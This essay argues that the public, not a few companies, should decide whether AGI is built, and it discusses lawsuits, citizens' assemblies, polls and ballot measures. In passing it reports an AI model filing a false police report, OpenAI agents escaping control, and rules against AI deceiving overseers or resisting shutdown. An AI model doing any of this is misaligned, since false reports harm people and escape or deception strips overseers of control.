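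AI that matches people at most mental work, known as artificial general intelligence (AGI), would change everybody's life. Some argue that in a democracy the choice of whether to build it belongs to everybody, but a few people at a few companies are making it. Safety rules are necessary but don't solve this problem, because they are based on the premise that someone will build AGI.

The public has to decide early whether to build AGI because it might not be able to decide later. If AGI governed better than officials do, people would be tempted to let it choose its own tasks and eventually society's priorities. Lazar and Pascal oppose that outcome but accept that a public might knowingly choose to build AGI. Even then, they would want deep public oversight and a well-funded public developer alongside the companies. They argue that companies that merely invite public input keep control because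 they decide which questions to ask.

Their precedent is human cloning, which many governments banned before anyone had produced a cloned child. But few people wanted a cloned child, no army needed one, and laboratories lost little money by giving up the work. Austria's vote on nuclear power in November 1978 is a closer comparison. The country had already built a nuclear power station at Zwentendorf, and the government wanted to open it. Voters refused by 50.5% to 49.5%, parliament banned nuclear power the following month, and the plant never opened. A public can therefore reject an expensive technology even after building it, as long as a law follows the vote.

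Garrison Lovely objects that AI companies ask people how they would adjust AI, never whether it should exist. Lovely raises the idea of a citizens' assembly or a "Brexit-scale referendum" on recursive self-improvement, and doubts that any public would allow such development. Asking about self-improvement is more useful than asking whether to build AI at all, since AI is already in wide use, but the question would need careful wording. In 2016, British voters chose to leave the European Union without choosing how to leave, and Parliament argued about it for more than three years. A vote against "self-improving AI" could cause a similar argument over what counts, because Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code. Voters would need a more specific proposal, such as a ban on letting AI train its successor unless a named person has approved each major step.

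Nobody voted on the car or the internet, and free societies don't normally make inventors ask permission. They make exceptions for nuclear plants and new medicines, because a mistake could harm people who never accepted the risk. Several AI executives have described their own products as dangerous enough to be among these exceptions.

### Asking a court to stop the companies

On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business in San Francisco to stop them from developing more advanced models. Much of the evidence in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) comes from the companies. The plaintiffs cite Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly", and Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance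 industry might not be able to cover an AI catastrophe. They also list incidents, including one in which an AI model sent a false report to the Philadelphia police.

Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the plaintiffs consider unlawful. These are recursive self-improvement, building AGI or superintelligence, and deploying three kinds of systems: those that pose catastrophic risks, those that hack other people's computers, and those that can escape their developers' control. Private groups can sue under the California law at issue only if the conduct cost them money or property. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that the plaintiffs say they had to divert resources from other work.

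The complaint about hacking is the most conventional, because breaking into computers is already illegal. A judge could order companies to prevent hacking without deciding anything about superintelligence. A ban on developing AGI would go much further, and judges usually leave decisions that large to legislatures.

Even if the plaintiffs won, a judge would have made the decision that Lazar and Pascal want the public to make. But under a court order, the companies would have to persuade a legislature to let them carry on, whereas now they can carry on until a legislature stops them. Voters could then hold the legislators responsible for their decision.

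State officials have made similar requests. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general asked a judge in September to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Eight other states want courts to bar the company from developing self-improving models unless it can ensure they are aligned with human values. OpenAI announced its September training pause after Florida's request, but it also disclosed another escape by its agents that month, so the lawsuit may not have been the reason.

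### Other countries, and voters who like AI

The usual objection to any proposal to stop is that other countries would continue. Swenson notes that President Trump has encouraged rapid development to keep the United States ahead of China. Austria's experience partly supports this objection. In 2000, the Czech Republic started up a nuclear plant at Temelín, about 50 kilometres from the Austrian border, so Austrians live with some of the risk they voted against.

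A vote in the United States would have more effect, because it would halt the companies in the lead. But Moonshot, a Chinese company, is close behind them, so Americans would soon need a way to respond to Chinese progress.

Voters could make their decision conditional. Many American states have agreed to give their electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only once the states that have joined hold a majority of electoral votes. Americans could likewise vote to halt recursive self-improvement once China adopted a ban that inspectors could verify. The vote would give their government a mandate to negotiate, and the country would not have fallen behind if the negotiations failed.

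Another reply is that voters may want what AI offers. In September, four people who pay for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on behalf of subscribers nationwide. They argue that the companies' leaders illegally agreed to slow down, which would give subscribers less for their money (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own, and four people can't speak for millions of subscribers. Still, plenty of people presumably both fear superintelligence and like their chatbot, and a fair ballot question would let them vote with both in mind.

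This reply weakens Torres's prediction that the public would probably end the whole enterprise, but not Lazar and Pascal's argument, because people who want AGI could vote for it.

### When companies asked the public

In 2023, Anthropic and a nonprofit called the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,002 Americans to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. The organizers recruited people who resembled American adults in age, gender, income and region, but left out anyone unfamiliar with generative AI. Participants voted on one another's statements on an online platform called Polis, and could add their own after casting 30 votes. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

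The software sorted participants into two groups according to how they voted. The researchers then gave each statement a score:

score = share of group A that agreed × share of group B that agreed

They kept statements that scored above about 0.72. If 86% of each group agreed with a statement, it would score 0.74 and pass. If everyone in group A agreed but only 70% of group B did, it would score 0.70 and fail, even though 85% of all participants would have supported it if the groups were the same size.

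This rule stops a large group from outvoting a small one, but it also discards the questions on which people disagree most, and those disagreements are the main reason people need politics. For example, participants were divided over whether AI should put the common good ahead of individual rights, so neither view entered the public's constitution.

Anthropic then trained two small models, one on the public's constitution and one on Anthropic's own. The two documents shared about half their ideas, but the public's emphasized balanced information and accessibility for people with disabilities more. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that the public's model showed less bias than the other model in all nine social categories tested, especially disability and physical appearance. The two models did equally well on language and mathematics, and users found them equally helpful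 and harmless. Both gave answers closer to the opinions of liberals than to those of conservatives.

The organisers alone decided how to turn votes into a model. They wrote 21 statements to get people started and removed submissions they considered duplicate, irrelevant or infeasible, which left 275. They chose the cut-off score so that the public's constitution would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's. They also removed statements about what the product should be able to do, so they would probably have removed a request for a less capable model. Anthropic treated both models as experiments. It later added one principle from the exercise, on disability rights, to the constitution it used for Claude 3.

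Lovely regards such exercises as little more than market research, which is slightly harsh because the organisers published their data and disclosed their judgment calls. But Lovely is right that Anthropic was free to use or ignore the answers. Anthropic also doubted that its team could have trained the models without close help from the training method's inventors, so a public body would have struggled to run the experiment alone.

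In 2016, Altman told *The New Yorker* about a more ambitious plan, in which OpenAI would let "wide swaths of the world" elect representatives to a new governance board. OpenAI never did this, as Torres points out. OpenAI's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence* describes experiments the company funded in 2023 in democratic decision-making about how AI should behave.

Microsoft tried a simpler method in September 2026, when it gave the public six weeks to comment on a draft code of conduct for its own models (Microsoft AI, *Humanist AI in practice*, 2026). The draft forbids the models from helping with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, using deception to evade human oversight, or resisting shutdown by authorised people (Gibson, *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, 2026). Microsoft plans to revise the code and use it from 2027.

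American federal agencies also have to invite comments on most rules they propose, and they must answer the significant ones. If an agency doesn't, a court can strike down the rule. Microsoft has promised to take feedback into account, but nobody can sue it for dismissing a good objection.

### What an assembly can settle

Citizens' assemblies give people more time and information than an online vote does. Organisers choose members by lot so that the group resembles the population, let them question experts, and ask them to agree on recommendations. While Belgium held the presidency of the EU Council in early 2024, it convened 60 people to discuss AI. The panel produced recommendations for European policy, but no government had to follow them.

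Two citizens' assemblies on other subjects show how much an assembly's effect depends on what politicians do with its recommendations. In April 2017, an Irish assembly of 99 citizens and a chair recommended replacing the country's constitutional near-ban on abortion. Parliament put the change to a referendum, and 66% of voters approved it in May 2018. In France, President Macron promised that a climate assembly's proposals would go forward "without filter", but he then rejected some of them, and parliament weakened others. Both assemblies were advisory. The Irish recommendation succeeded because politicians put it to a binding public vote.

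A legislature could commit itself by law from the start to vote in public on an assembly's proposal within 60 days, and to hold a referendum if it voted no. Landemore's proposed assembly on the pace of frontier AI would need a similar arrangement in every country that took part, because there is no world parliament to enforce its decision.

An assembly on recursive self-improvement would also need to see the evidence. Because Anthropic redacted so much of METR's autumn report, members who relied on published material would know much less than the companies trying to persuade them. The law could let assembly members question METR's staff in private, under the same confidentiality rules that bind a jury in a trade secrets case.

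### Public concern and public control

Americans are worried about AI. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

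These polls don't show that most people would vote to stop AI development. Someone who wants AI to develop more slowly may still want it developed, and someone who is "somewhat concerned" about extinction may worry more about other things, such as their electricity bill. In a 2026 Pew survey that Torres cites, half of adults were more concerned than excited about AI and 10% were more excited than concerned, which leaves about four in ten who were neither.

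The midterm elections of November 2026, when Democrats won both houses of Congress, gave voters their best chance so far to act on these worries. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* explains that candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, children's use of chatbots, and electricity bills that they blamed on data centres. But Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concluded that AI didn't seem to decide votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

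Politicians can ignore what a majority thinks about an issue if few of those voters would change their vote over it. Suppose 640 of a district's 1,000 voters think AI is developing too fast, and their representative, who disagrees, won the last election by 530 votes to 470. If 3% of the 640, about 19 people, switch from the representative to the opponent over AI, the representative still wins by 511 to 489. If 5% switch, the representative loses by 502 to 498.

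Money affects which candidates voters hear about. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict AI rules, started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Transformer found that the industry's groups did poorly in the midterms and groups favouring safety did well. These results ease the fear that the industry could simply buy the outcome. But Anthropic had given $20 million to Public First Action, one of the groups on the other side, so the contest was partly between AI companies.

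Companies can also lobby the winners. Public Citizen's *Big Tech Sends Hypocritical AI ‘Warning’ Letter* accuses AI companies of warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks while fighting to weaken or block safeguards.

### Slow legislatures and rich companies

In a February podcast that Lovely quotes, Amodei suggested that representative governments might one day have input into Claude's constitution. He said he wouldn't do it yet "because the legislative process is so slow". Legislatures are often slow, but in 2008 Congress approved a $700 billion bank rescue within two weeks of the Treasury's request.

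More importantly, legislative delay hurts whoever needs the legislature to act. Current law lets a company take any step that Congress hasn't forbidden, so delay helps the company. If Congress had already required approval for certain steps, the company would have to wait. This is a strong practical argument for requiring a decision beforehand, as Lazar and Pascal want. But an indecisive legislature might hold up AI that could cure a disease, so the law could cover only the most dangerous steps and set a deadline for each decision.

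The doubt about wealth is harder to answer, since democracies have often failed to restrain rich companies. Direct votes on California ballot measures provide evidence on both sides. In 1988, insurers spent more than $60 million to defeat Proposition 103, while its supporters spent about $3 million. Voters passed it anyway, and insurers there still need an elected commissioner's approval to change car insurance prices. In 2020, Uber, Lyft and other app companies spent about $200 million on Proposition 22, which let them avoid treating their drivers as employees. It passed with 59% of the vote, and legislators need a seven-eighths majority to amend it.

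Direct votes can therefore protect a company from legislators as effectively as they can restrain the company. AI companies could also spend far more than Uber and Lyft did. At Anthropic's August rate, $200 million is little more than one day's revenue.

### What would bind a company

A company has to obey a statute, a court order or the conditions of a licence, but not a poll, a public comment or a citizens' assembly's report. To gain control, the public therefore has to be able to start or change one of the binding measures. The bills pending in Congress would let officials block a dangerous model, but would leave the public to influence those officials through ordinary elections.

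In a stronger design, an assembly would propose which steps are dangerous enough to need permission, such as training a successor AI with little human involvement, and the legislature or the voters would turn the proposal into law. A regulator would then decide individual cases. The law could expire every two years unless legislators renewed it, so that people could loosen or tighten it as they learned more. If it expired, companies should still need permission for all the listed steps until legislators acted. Otherwise, companies would gain from blocking the renewal.

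Californians could attempt something like this without Congress, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta are all based in the state. In 2018, Californians voted to ban the sale of pork from farms that keep breeding pigs in very small pens, even if the farm is in another state, and the US Supreme Court upheld the ban in 2023. A similar measure could ban the sale of AI models developed without approval.

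A simple sales ban would miss a company that kept its best model in Texas for its own research. To cover that company, the measure would have to bar companies from selling any AI in California unless their internal use had been approved. Few companies could afford to give up the California market, but they would challenge such a broad condition in court, and Congress could override it. The measure would also come late, because Californians can't vote on it at a regular election until November 2028.
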